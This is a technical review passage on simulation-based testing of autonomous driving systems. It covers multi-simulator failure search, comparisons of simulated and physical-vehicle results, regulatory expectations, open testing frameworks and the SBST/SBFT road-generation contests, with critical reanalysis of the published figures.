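MultiSim can also use a classifier to predict which roads the simulators will disagree on, and skip simulating them. For TCP, this raised the average number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3. For DAVE-2 and ViT, it made little difference (23.0 to 25.3 and 15.5 to 15.8). The training data came from ten earlier searches for each network, so the classifier is worth training only for a team that will run many more searches.

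### SimFusion

MultiSim needs two simulations for every road it tests, while SimFusion chooses one simulator for each scenario. SimFusion uses the fast simulator if it predicts that the detailed one would give the same verdict, and otherwise uses the detailed one.

The method works as follows:

1. Both simulators run a set of sample scenarios, and a program labels each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's inputs, such as the car's speed.
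3. NSGA-II generates new scenarios. If the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the fast simulator runs the scenario. Otherwise the detailed one does.
4. After the search, the detailed simulator checks the failures found in the fast one.

For emergency braking, the classifier uses the seven sample scenarios most similar to the new one. If all seven count equally and the simulators agreed on six, the estimated probability that they will agree on the new scenario is 6/7, or 0.86, and it runs in the fast simulator. If they agreed on five, the estimate is 0.71 and the new scenario runs in the detailed simulator.

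Sorokin and colleagues tested this on two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a small Python version of Autoware, ran in CARLA and in a lightweight simulator that used true positions and a bicycle model of the vehicle. It was tested in two situations, one requiring emergency braking for a pedestrian and the other involving a slower car cutting in. The motion planner FrenetiX drove a motorway scenario in BeamNG.tech and CommonRoad, and MultiDrive kept the scenarios consistent.

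### How often the fast and detailed simulators agreed

Across 592 sample scenarios, the fast and detailed simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

These rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the fast simulator can find failures. A program that marked every scenario as a pass, without simulating anything, would match the detailed simulator at least 77% of the time for Autoware Mini and 61% for FrenetiX. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini, and about 4% for FrenetiX.

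The paper leaves it unclear whether the fast simulators more often missed failures or reported false ones. According to its text, missed failures were more common. But the precision and recall figures in a footnote fit the agreement rates only if the figures for the two driving systems are swapped. Once swapped, they imply that false failures were more common, by about three to one for Autoware Mini and about two to one for FrenetiX.

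The classifiers' F1 scores, which ranged from 0.75 for FrenetiX to 0.87 for emergency braking, should also be compared with a baseline. If these scores measure how well the classifiers recognise agreement, always predicting "agree" would score about 0.77 for FrenetiX and 0.88 for Autoware Mini. That prediction would be useless because it would send every scenario to the fast simulator. A better test of a classifier is whether it helps the search find more failures.

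### What SimFusion gained

The table shows how many failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, on average. The surrogate-assisted method skipped a simulation when the predicted fitness scores were clear enough.

| Test | Hours per search | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
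| FrenetiX on a motorway | 6 | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion had the highest average in all three tests. The individual runs support its lead for emergency braking but not its lead over the surrogate-assisted method for FrenetiX (see the section on measuring algorithms). Its lead over detailed-only testing for cut-in is borderline, because the published counts give a large effect size of 0.83 but a two-sided rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

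To measure the classifier's contribution, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. The researchers conclude that the gains come from learning where detailed simulation helps, not merely from having two simulators.

Mixing simulators appears to have contributed more than the classifier. For FrenetiX, random mixing raised the number of failures found from 16 to about 36, based on the classifier's 22% lead, and the classifier raised it to 44. If the 17% applies to emergency braking, random mixing found about 211 failures there, compared with 76 for detailed-only testing. A team could get much of the benefit from random mixing, which requires no training data.

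Saving time can't fully explain why mixing helps so much, because in the cut-in test SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than detailed-only testing (305 against 320) and still found more failures. One possible reason is that the fast simulator's scores lead the search to different scenarios, some of which also fail in the detailed simulator.

### Training costs and missed failures

Over all 18 searches, SimFusion used 3,085 detailed runs, 31% fewer than the 4,500 in detailed-only testing. The training data required another 592 detailed runs, which reduces the saving to 18%. A team that ran only one search for each of the three tests would need about 1,100 detailed runs with SimFusion and 750 without it. The method therefore saves detailed runs only if the team reuses the training data, as is also true of time.

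If a scenario passes in the fast simulator, SimFusion never checks it in the detailed one, so it can miss failures. When the researchers ran a sample of these scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX.

In emergency braking, about 170 scenarios per search ran in the fast simulator. Even if all of them had passed there, and 20% of those passes were really failures, the search would have missed about 34 failures, compared with 247 found. The same calculation for FrenetiX gives about 10 missed failures, compared with 44 found. These figures are rough, but the loss seems acceptable when the aim is to find many failures. It would matter much more to a tester who wants to show that a set of scenarios is safe.

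Missed failures can also misdirect the search, because NSGA-II may stop exploring near a scenario that wrongly appears safe. One remedy is to randomly select a small share of the scenarios that pass in the fast simulator, rerun them in the detailed simulator, and add the results to the classifier's training data throughout the search.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) combines fast and detailed runs in another way. It first finds failures in a fast simulator, then uses them as demonstrations to guide a learning algorithm in a detailed one. The algorithm can adapt a failure that works slightly differently there, or reject it as false. This method found failures faster than searching only in the detailed simulator, but it depends on the fast simulator producing failures that are useful starting points. In the cut-in test, the fast simulator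 found no failures that the detailed one confirmed.

MFBO-Drive, from *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026), chooses the next scenario and its level of detail together. It can adjust settings such as the frame rate within one simulator, so the tester doesn't have to move scenarios between simulators.

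### When agreement works as a filter

Digital siblings and MultiSim discard failures on which simulators disagree, while SimFusion runs scenarios in the detailed simulator when it predicts a disagreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that would not happen in reality, from false confidence, which occurs when a simulator misses a real failure. Requiring simulators to agree reduces false alarms but can increase false confidence, so the choice of approach depends on which error is worse.

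Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scenarios would fail in reality. Each simulator detects 80% of these failures and also reports a failure in 5% of the 950 safe scenarios. If the two simulators make their errors independently, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Real failures reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in one chosen simulator | 40 | 48 |
| Failure in both simulators | 32 | 2 |
| Failure in at least one simulator | 48 | 93 |

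Under these assumptions, requiring agreement removes nearly all false alarms but also eight real failures. This is a good trade for a developer who has time to investigate only 30 or 40 cases.

But simulators' errors are often not independent. The filter keeps any false alarm that comes from a flaw both simulators share. If only one simulator models the cause of a failure, the filter will discard that failure every time. For example, a car that skids on a wet bend in BeamNG will not skid in CommonRoad, because CommonRoad's motion model has no friction.

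In the PeVi results, keeping only the violations on which both simulators agree would have discarded 151 of the 229 safety violations found in PreScan, but only 24 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* describes PreScan as stronger on physics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger on sensors, so some of the discarded violations may be real problems that only one simulator can reproduce. Even so, the study recommends relying mainly on results that hold in several simulators.

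In another example, from MultiSim, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane in BeamNG when a short stretch of road led into a left-hand bend. It stayed in its lane on the same road in Donkey, so MultiSim would discard the failure. But TCP took a similar shortcut in Donkey and Udacity, on roads where a short, sharp left-hand bend led into a sharp right-hand one. Cutting across short bends may therefore be a real weakness of such networks that appears only when a simulator shows the next stretch of road in a certain way.

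Disagreements also tend to occur near the boundary between passing and failing. In MultiSim's feature maps, the roads on which the classifier predicted disagreement lay between the failing and passing cells. Testers looking for clear failures to fix lose little by discarding these roads, but the roads are among the most informative for testers who want to know how sharp a bend the car can handle.

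Flaky failures are another problem. If a car fails in 30% of runs in each of two simulators, running the test once in each will show a failure in both only 9% of the time. The rule used to validate MultiSim's failures is stricter because the car must fail in all five runs. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs would pass this check 59% of the time, and one that occurs in 30% of runs would almost never pass.

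A more careful approach is to use agreement between simulators to decide which failures to investigate first. Developers can start with failures that occur in both simulators. When a failure occurs in only one, they can check whether the other simulator models the suspected cause at all. If it doesn't, as with CommonRoad and the wet bend, a pass in that simulator is no reason to dismiss the failure. If both simulators model the cause in similar detail, it is more plausible that the failure is a simulation artefact.

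## Checking simulated results against physical vehicles

Even when simulators agree, testers have to run the same scenarios with a physical vehicle to find out whether a failure would happen on a road. They have to count both false alarms (scenarios that fail only in simulation) and false confidence (scenarios that fail only with the physical vehicle).

### Counting both errors

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated results with those from a full-size car running Apollo 3.5. They built a copy of a Californian test track in LGSVL and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on. The inputs were the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within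 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe.

The researchers repeated seven of these tests on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The table shows all 23 track runs.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
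| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The false-alarm rate is 3/8, or 38%, and the false-confidence rate is 1/15, or 7%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 9% to 76% for false alarms and 0.2% to 32% for false confidence.

The rates also depend on how a test is judged to have failed. If one unsafe run is enough, both tests that failed in simulation also failed on the track, so there were no false alarms. But one of the five tests that passed in simulation failed on the track, which raises the false-confidence rate to 20%.

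A low false-confidence rate can still mean many missed failures, because most simulated tests pass. If 7% of all the simulated passes were unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 unsafe tests, compared with about 16 from the 26 simulated failures. The 7% is probably too high for a typical pass, since three of the five passing tests repeated on the track were close to the failures. Even so, a tester who takes only simulated failures to the track can't measure this error.

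Track runs of the same test also varied. In one test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs, perhaps partly because someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for such differences, Fremont and colleagues fed the timing from four track runs back into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. Measured by dynamic time warping, the simulated paths were on average 0.9 to 1.4 m from the track path but 0.2 to 0.4 m from each other. Variation between simulator runs therefore explains little of the gap between simulation and track.

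Such tests are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Model cars and disturbed images

Physical tests are much cheaper with model cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale Donkey Car around an 11 m track and a virtual car around a simulated copy of the track. They tested the steering networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which all drove 50 laps without leaving either track. To provoke failures, they disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. In total, they ran 642 laps, half of them on the physical track.

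With the ordinary disturbances, the car left the track in 197 of 285 simulated laps and 206 of 285 physical ones. Although these totals are similar, individual results disagreed in both directions. Of 86 simulated passes, 25 failed physically, a false-confidence rate of 29%. Together with the totals, this suggests that about 18 of roughly 200 simulated failures passed physically, a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The false-alarm rate is rough because the paper's other counts add up to 88 simulated passes instead of 86.

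In the full-size car study, false alarms had the higher rate. One likely reason for the difference is that the cars failed at different rates. Heavy blur or fog makes a network fail both in simulation and on a physical vehicle, so most simulated failures recur. In the pedestrian test, failures were rare and depended on exact timing, so a small shift in timing could prevent them. Error rates from one study therefore may not apply to a campaign with a very different share of failures.

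Stocco and colleagues also report that nearly 60% of results carry over, but this figure compares severity scores instead of verdicts. The score depends on whether the car got back onto the track and how early it left. With ordinary disturbances, the physical and simulated scores were the same in 58% of cases, the physical score was worse in 27%, and the simulated score was worse in 15%. With adversarial attacks, the physical score was never worse, and the simulated score was worse in 16 of 36 cases. Chauffeur stayed on the track in all 12 attacked laps with the physical car but only four in the simulator. The researchers think noise in real images makes the attacks less effective.

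The study tested different versions of each network in simulation and in the real world, one trained on simulated images and the other on real ones. This is a weakness because some disagreements between the results may come from the difference in training.

The study also tested a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. The researchers measured how much a network's steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. The 42 passes with above-median variation included 21 of the 25 that failed physically. Skipping the other 44 would save about 3.7 hours at the stated five minutes per run, although the paper reports 12.8 hours.

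### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

A comparison of verdicts doesn't show which part of the simulation is wrong. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) looked for the cause by running the same driving software in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical tests. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the software controlled a physical car but received only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, the car used its own sensors, and a program added virtual objects to their data.

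The vehicle was again a Donkey Car. Infrared cameras tracked its position 100 times a second so the virtual car could follow it. The researchers tested a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, while the harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room. The table shows how many runs failed.

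| System and course | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, harder | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, other room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, other room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

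On the harder course, the same simulator gave false alarms for DAVE-2 and false confidence for the modular system. For DAVE-2, the direction of the error also reversed between rooms.

The simulated car's motion was inaccurate. For example, its left turns had an average radius of about 1 m instead of 1.8 m. But using a physical car with simulated sensor data did not remove the false alarms, while mixed reality matched the physical failure counts in every test. The sensor data therefore seem to have mattered more than the car's motion. When the researchers gave the modular system the true obstacle positions on the harder course, it passed all eight runs, both physically and in simulation.

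The evidence is strongest for the false alarms. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of less than 1% that a difference as large as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance. The corresponding probability is about 8% for the modular system on the harder course and about 10% for DAVE-2 in the other room.

DAVE-2 had also not been trained on simulated images, which may explain its failures in the simulator. Training one version on simulated images and another on real ones, as in *Mind the Gap!*, avoids this problem, but the tester is then comparing two different networks. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though to a different degree.

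Drone researchers also test in stages. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), a simulated drone first ran with all its software on ordinary computers and then with the control hardware used in the field. The team also flew real drones at sites that included a flat field and a gully on a Michigan farm. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) describes repeating the same test at each stage and using the differences to improve the simulation.

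Car testers can use the same procedure, but they can't assume that results will agree as closely between stages. A drone over farmland has to cope with wind and changes in ground height, whereas a car depends on tyre grip and lane markings, and other road users may react to it from a few metres away. The sensor data also remain simulated after the control hardware is added, and those data were the main problem in the model-car tests.

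### What 235 studies measured

Few studies compare verdicts, even in research on the reality gap. For their October 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus for English-language publications from 2018 onwards and found 4,195. They excluded 1,009 without verifiable peer review, 2,899 that were off topic and 52 surveys, which left 235 studies. Three reviewers divided most of the screening, so another team might have selected a slightly different set.

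Of these studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it. The mapping sorts most of their measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measures from more than one family, and only three cover all four. Safety outcomes appear in 34 studies, but just eight report pass/fail results or how often the driving system disengaged.

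Most studies therefore can't show whether a more realistic simulator gives more accurate verdicts. A better camera image, for example, may not change how the car drives. Even a study that uses several kinds of measures doesn't necessarily trace an error from the sensor data to the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full pass/fail table.

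They also warn that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical outcomes. The digital siblings study, for example, used a third simulator as its reference. On the harder course, the modular system would probably also have passed all eight runs in a second simulator with equally clean lidar data. The two simulators would then have agreed on a result that was wrong for half of the physical runs.

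### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system failing to detect a pedestrian in fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider the standard relevant to judging simulation evidence but want researchers to turn its objectives into measurable limits on how far a simulation may differ from reality. UN guidelines for assessing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. Anyone who extends conclusions beyond the compared scenarios should justify doing so.

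The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The proposal for the global version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests, as well as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

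The rules leave much of the argument for a vehicle's safety to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March 2026 that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The European Commission stated in an explanatory proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that assessors may run their own confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's capabilities.

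Regulators are also discussing virtual tests for other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

### Which claims need a physical test

Researchers can compare testing algorithms without a physical car if they limit their conclusions to the simulator. For example, the number of simulations needed to find a failure depends on the algorithm, the driving system and the simulator. Claims about real-world failures or safety need physical evidence.

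| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Algorithm A finds more failures than B in this simulator | Repeated searches with equal budgets |
| A's failures also occur in other simulators | Reruns in those simulators |
| A's failures would happen with a real car | Physical runs of a random sample of the failures |
| A finds more real failures than B | Physical runs of random samples from both algorithms |
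| The scenarios that passed are safe | Physical runs of a random sample of the passes |
| The car has a certain failure rate in traffic | Physical runs, and data on how often each scenario occurs |

Physical tests can reverse a ranking of testing methods based on simulated failures. Suppose method A finds 100 failures in simulation and method B finds 60. If 30% of A's failures and 70% of B's recur on a physical vehicle, A has found 30 real failures and B has found 42.

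A sample of 30 randomly chosen failures can be useful. If 21 of them recur, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 51% to 85%. Testing each failure three times would take 90 runs, or about two days of driving at the pace of the full-size car study, plus time to set up each scenario.

Showing that a vehicle is safe in the scenarios it passed in simulation takes more work. Even if it passes 300 randomly chosen scenarios from that set in physical tests, it could still fail up to about 1% of the rest. Estimating its failure rate in traffic is harder still, because search methods are designed to find unusual scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes early models for estimating the probability of failure per scenario and for reasoning about how well simulated results match real ones.

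## Existing frameworks and competitions for comparing testing algorithms

To compare two testing algorithms, a researcher has to connect both to a simulator, connect the simulator to a driving system, and write an oracle and a fitness function. This setup can take longer than the experiment. Even moving the PeVi test to a second simulator took considerable work.

Several groups have published frameworks that let others replace one part of a test and keep the rest. Other groups run competitions in which the organisers test every algorithm on the same set-up.

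### OpenSBT

Sorokin and colleagues built OpenSBT (2023) on pymoo, a Python library of optimisation algorithms that includes NSGA-II. A researcher can replace four parts separately:

- The **simulator adapter** takes a batch of scenarios, runs them and returns the position, direction and speed of every road user at each time step.
- The **fitness function** calculates scores from this record.
- The **criticality function** is the oracle and uses the same record.
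- The **optimiser** chooses the scenarios. It can be an existing pymoo algorithm, a new one written in pymoo's format, or a separate program that controls the whole search.

The researcher then lists the inputs and their limits. In the CARLA example, the inputs are the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 m/s), the car's speed (1 to 22 m/s) and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 60 m). Every simulator adapter returns the same kind of record, so the same fitness function works for CARLA and PreScan.

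The scenario itself is harder to share. The CARLA example uses a file in ASAM's OpenSCENARIO format, but PreScan supported that standard only partly and needed a file in its own format. Anyone comparing the two simulators would still have to write the scenario twice and check that the versions match.

OpenSBT's two examples do not form a comparison. One used NSGA-II to test a research institute's braking system in CARLA, and the other used NSGAII-DT to test a different braking system in PreScan. The simulator, the system and the algorithm all changed, so nobody could attribute a difference in results to any one of them.

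Engineers at the car supplier DENSO used OpenSBT to compare several search algorithms on a braking system. They said the framework made the comparison easier, but the paper gives no measurements to support this. Sorokin and colleagues planned to measure the benefit by timing groups of students as they built the same tests with and without OpenSBT. SimFusion also used OpenSBT to compare four methods.

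### DriveTester

Researchers who tested Apollo lost their usual simulator when LG discontinued LGSVL, and CARLA had no stable connection to Apollo. *DriveTester* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2024) therefore provides a small traffic simulator for Apollo, with four published testing algorithms ported to it.

DriveTester sends the positions of other road users directly to Apollo as if Apollo's perception module had detected them. Apollo returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car using simple motion equations. The tests therefore cover Apollo's route choice, prediction, planning and control, but not its perception or situations where the car skids.

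Two adaptors connect each algorithm to the simulator. If an algorithm specifies a bicycle in front of the car, the scenario adaptor converts this into a position and a path that the simulator can use. After the run, the feedback adaptor extracts the data the algorithm needs for its next choice, such as the path the car took. The researcher selects the algorithm, its settings, the map and the oracle in one configuration file.

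Cheng, Zhou and Xie ran the four algorithms and random search for two hours each in two situations. The table shows how many violations each one found.

| Situation | Random | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor | SAMOTA | DriveFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 44 | 48 | 55 | 46 | 32 |
| Crossing a junction | 40 | 54 | 69 | 50 | 30 |

Random search beat DriveFuzz in both situations and came close to AVFuzzer and SAMOTA in left turns. The paper reports no repeated searches. If violations occurred independently, two counts of around 50 would often differ by about 10 by chance, and near-copies of the same failure probably increase this variation. BehAVExplor found 11 more violations than random search in left turns, which could easily be chance, and 29 more at the junction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

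The three people who built DriveTester also created BehAVExplor. They ported the competing algorithms to DriveTester themselves, and porting can make an algorithm less effective. For example, an algorithm that searches for dangerous weather loses its advantage in a simulator without camera images.

Cheng, Zhou and Xie conclude that the algorithms kept their performance on DriveTester, but they give no results from the original platforms for comparison. DriveFuzz needed less than four minutes per violation on DriveTester, while Naziri and Stocco quote 19 minutes for it in a different set-up. Because the set-ups differ, the gap is weak evidence about DriveFuzz itself.

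### Drivora

Two of DriveTester's three developers later worked on Drivora (2026), a separate framework for CARLA. It includes 12 driving systems and five testing methods. Researchers can replace the testing method, the driving system and the starting scenario, but not the simulator.

A pedestrian test would go through Drivora as follows:

1. An installation script takes the names of the driving system and the testing method and the CARLA version, and sets up the software they need.
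2. Another script generates starting scenarios, for example ten routes of 50 to 200 m in one of CARLA's towns. The researcher adds a pedestrian who crosses the road.
3. A configuration file names the testing method, the driving system and the starting scenario.
4. The testing method creates four variants in which the pedestrian starts walking at different times.
5. Drivora divides the four variants between two containers, which are isolated software environments that run at the same time.
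6. In each container, the call `setup_env()` prepares the simulator, the road users and the driving system. The call `run_step()` then advances the simulation by one step and returns the system's driving commands. It repeats until the run ends.
7. At every step, Drivora records the time, the state of all road users and traffic lights, and the driving system's internal logs.
8. The oracle checks each recording for a collision, and the fitness function calculates the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. Suppose that these distances are 3.1, 0, 0.8 and 6.4 m. The second variant is a failure.
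9. The testing method keeps the second and third variants and changes them slightly for the next round.

A new driving system has to support only these two calls, so its developers do not need to know which algorithm will test it.

Drivora's scenario format, OpenScenario, is different from ASAM's similarly named OpenSCENARIO standard. In ASAM's format, a pedestrian can start walking when the car is 20 m away. Drivora's template instead gives each road user a list of points to follow and a start time. Cheng and colleagues chose such basic parameters because scenarios from very different testing methods can be broken down into them.

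But fixed start times can make the same file an easier test for one driving system than for another. Suppose a pedestrian starts crossing after 4 s at a point 60 m along the route. A car averaging 10 m/s is 20 m away at that moment, while a more cautious one averaging 7 m/s is 32 m away. This matters when comparing driving systems, but not when comparing two testing algorithms on the same system.

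Drivora's paper contains only demonstrations and does not compare the five testing methods. Cheng and colleagues plan systematic experiments. They found that the number of scenarios completed in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of containers, but they do not report whether the heavier load changes any verdicts.

### PCLA and Sim-ATAV

PCLA (Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) is another framework for testing driving systems in CARLA. According to a comparison by Drivora's developers, it runs hand-written scenarios one at a time, with one tested car, and does not support search algorithms. PCLA may help researchers who need a driving system to test, but they would have to add the search themselves.

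Sim-ATAV is an older framework for Webots, an open-source robot simulator. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (Tuncali, 2019) describes two ways to choose scenarios. One uses covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any small group of inputs. The other uses S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB tool that searches for a violation of a formal requirement. Users can combine the two by starting the search from the covering array. Users also supply the software that drives the cars.

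Frameworks can become outdated quickly. Tuncali's installation guide, for example, requires Python 3.7, the 2019 version of Webots, and exact versions of several libraries, some of which come from the developer's university page or another person's website. If one of these pages disappears, new users may be unable to install the framework.

| Framework | Simulators | Driving systems | Testing algorithms | Published comparison of algorithms | Signs of maintenance |
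|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSBT (2023) | CARLA and PreScan; others through an adapter | Two emergency-braking systems; others through an adapter | Those in pymoo, NSGAII-DT | None in its paper; four methods in SimFusion | In use for SimFusion in 2026 |
| DriveTester (2024) | Its own traffic simulator | Apollo | Random search and four others | Five algorithms in two situations | Developers promised upkeep in 2024 |
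| PCLA (2025) | CARLA | Ready-made driving systems | None | None | Published in 2025 |
| Drivora (2026) | CARLA | 12 | Five | None | Developers plan to maintain and extend it |
| Sim-ATAV (2019) | Webots | Supplied by the user, with some examples | Covering arrays, S-TaLiRo | None in its tutorial | Instructions for 2019 software |

A promise to maintain a framework is weak evidence that it will be maintained, so it also helps to check when the code last changed and try installing it. Only OpenSBT offers a choice of simulators. Drivora and PCLA both include ready-made driving systems, but only Drivora also includes algorithms to test them.

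### The road-generation contest

From 2021 to 2024, a yearly workshop on search-based testing (called SBST until 2022 and SBFT since) ran a contest for lane-keeping tests in BeamNG.tech. Entrants submitted road-generating programs, which the organisers ran.

A road must fit on a 200 by 200 m map and must not cross itself or have extremely sharp bends. The scene is always a flat two-lane road across a grass field on a sunny day. The contest software rejects invalid roads without simulating them, but the time spent generating them is lost.

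The first contest tested one system, BeamNG.AI, the simulator's built-in driver, which has access to the whole road in advance. The organisers later added a Dave-2 steering network, which uses only camera images. In the main settings, a run with BeamNG.AI failed when more than 85% of the car was outside its lane. The threshold for Dave-2, which drove more slowly, was 10%.

| Year | Entries | Time per search | Basis of the ranking | Result |
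|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 2 or 5 hours | Several separate measures, with no overall score | Frenetic and GABExploit found the most failures |
| 2022 | 6 | 1 hour of generation and 2 hours of simulated driving | 60% variety of failures, 20% speed, 20% share of valid roads | AmbieGen won |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 hours | Variety of failures | CRAG won, ahead of RIGAA and WOGAN |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 hours | Variety of failures, by two methods | CRAG won, ahead of AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle |

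*SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi et al., 2021) reports that Frenetic and GABExploit triggered at least ten times as many failures as the other three entries. GABExploit triggered more than 120 failures in some searches and none in others, so a single search could have made it look like the best entry or the worst. The organisers saw the lack of an established way to compare generators as a major problem, and each later contest used a new scoring rule.

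In 2023, the ranking depended on a map with four features: the number of directions the road takes, its sharpest curvature, how much the steering varies, and the car's average position in the lane. The organisers divided each feature into ten intervals, giving 10,000 cells. A generator's score was the number of cells where it found a failure, divided by the number of cells the generators collectively reached.

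*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) gives CRAG a total score of 0.222, against 0.151 for RIGAA and 0.070 for WOGAN. Its table appears to swap the columns for the two driving systems. It lists ten times as much coverage for WOGAN on Dave-2 as on BeamNG.AI, although WOGAN averaged 0.4 failures per search on Dave-2 and 22.8 on BeamNG.AI. Swapping the columns back would not change the totals.

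This score depends on who else takes part, so scores from different years are not comparable. A generator that reaches 8 of 100 cells scores 0.08, but if another entrant adds 60 new cells, the same result scores 0.05.

### Why the most failures did not win

In 2024, half of the score came from the feature map and half from clusters of similar failures. The cluster half gave equal weight to how many clusters a generator reached and how evenly its failures were spread. The figures below, from *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024), are averages over six searches per system.

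| Generator | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Variety score, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Variety score, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found more than three times as many failures in BeamNG.AI as either rival, but the failures were similar to one another, and OptAngle came last. CRAG won because of its results with Dave-2. With BeamNG.AI alone, AmbieGenVAE would have come first, but by a margin too small to mean much after six searches.

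The contest's evenness measure differs slightly from the entropy in *SimFusion*. The contest divided entropy by the logarithm of the total number of clusters, rather than the number the generator reached, so a generator that spreads its failures evenly over only a few clusters scores lower in the contest. For example, a generator whose failures are split evenly between two of ten clusters scores 0.30 in the contest and 1 in *SimFusion*.

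The organisers reused the 2023 set-up, so comparing the two contests gives some idea of progress. CRAG found about as many failures with BeamNG.AI as the year before, but its average with Dave-2 rose from 6.0 to 16.8. Part of the increase came from running more tests in the same three hours, perhaps because the computer was different. The share of CRAG's tests that failed also rose, from about 4% to 8%, which suggests that the new version was better at choosing roads that cause failures.

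### Selecting and ordering existing tests

In related contests held since 2025 at SBFT and at ICST, a software-testing conference, entrants no longer generate roads. They receive tests that have already run and must pick out those likely to fail. This helps developers who want to repeat old tests after a software update but lack the time to run them all.

The tests come from SensoDat, a public collection of 32,580 lane-keeping runs. According to *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), three generators from the earlier contests produced them: Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen. In 2025, entrants selected a subset of the tests. The organisers' slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, list measures such as the share of selected tests that fail and how varied the selection is.

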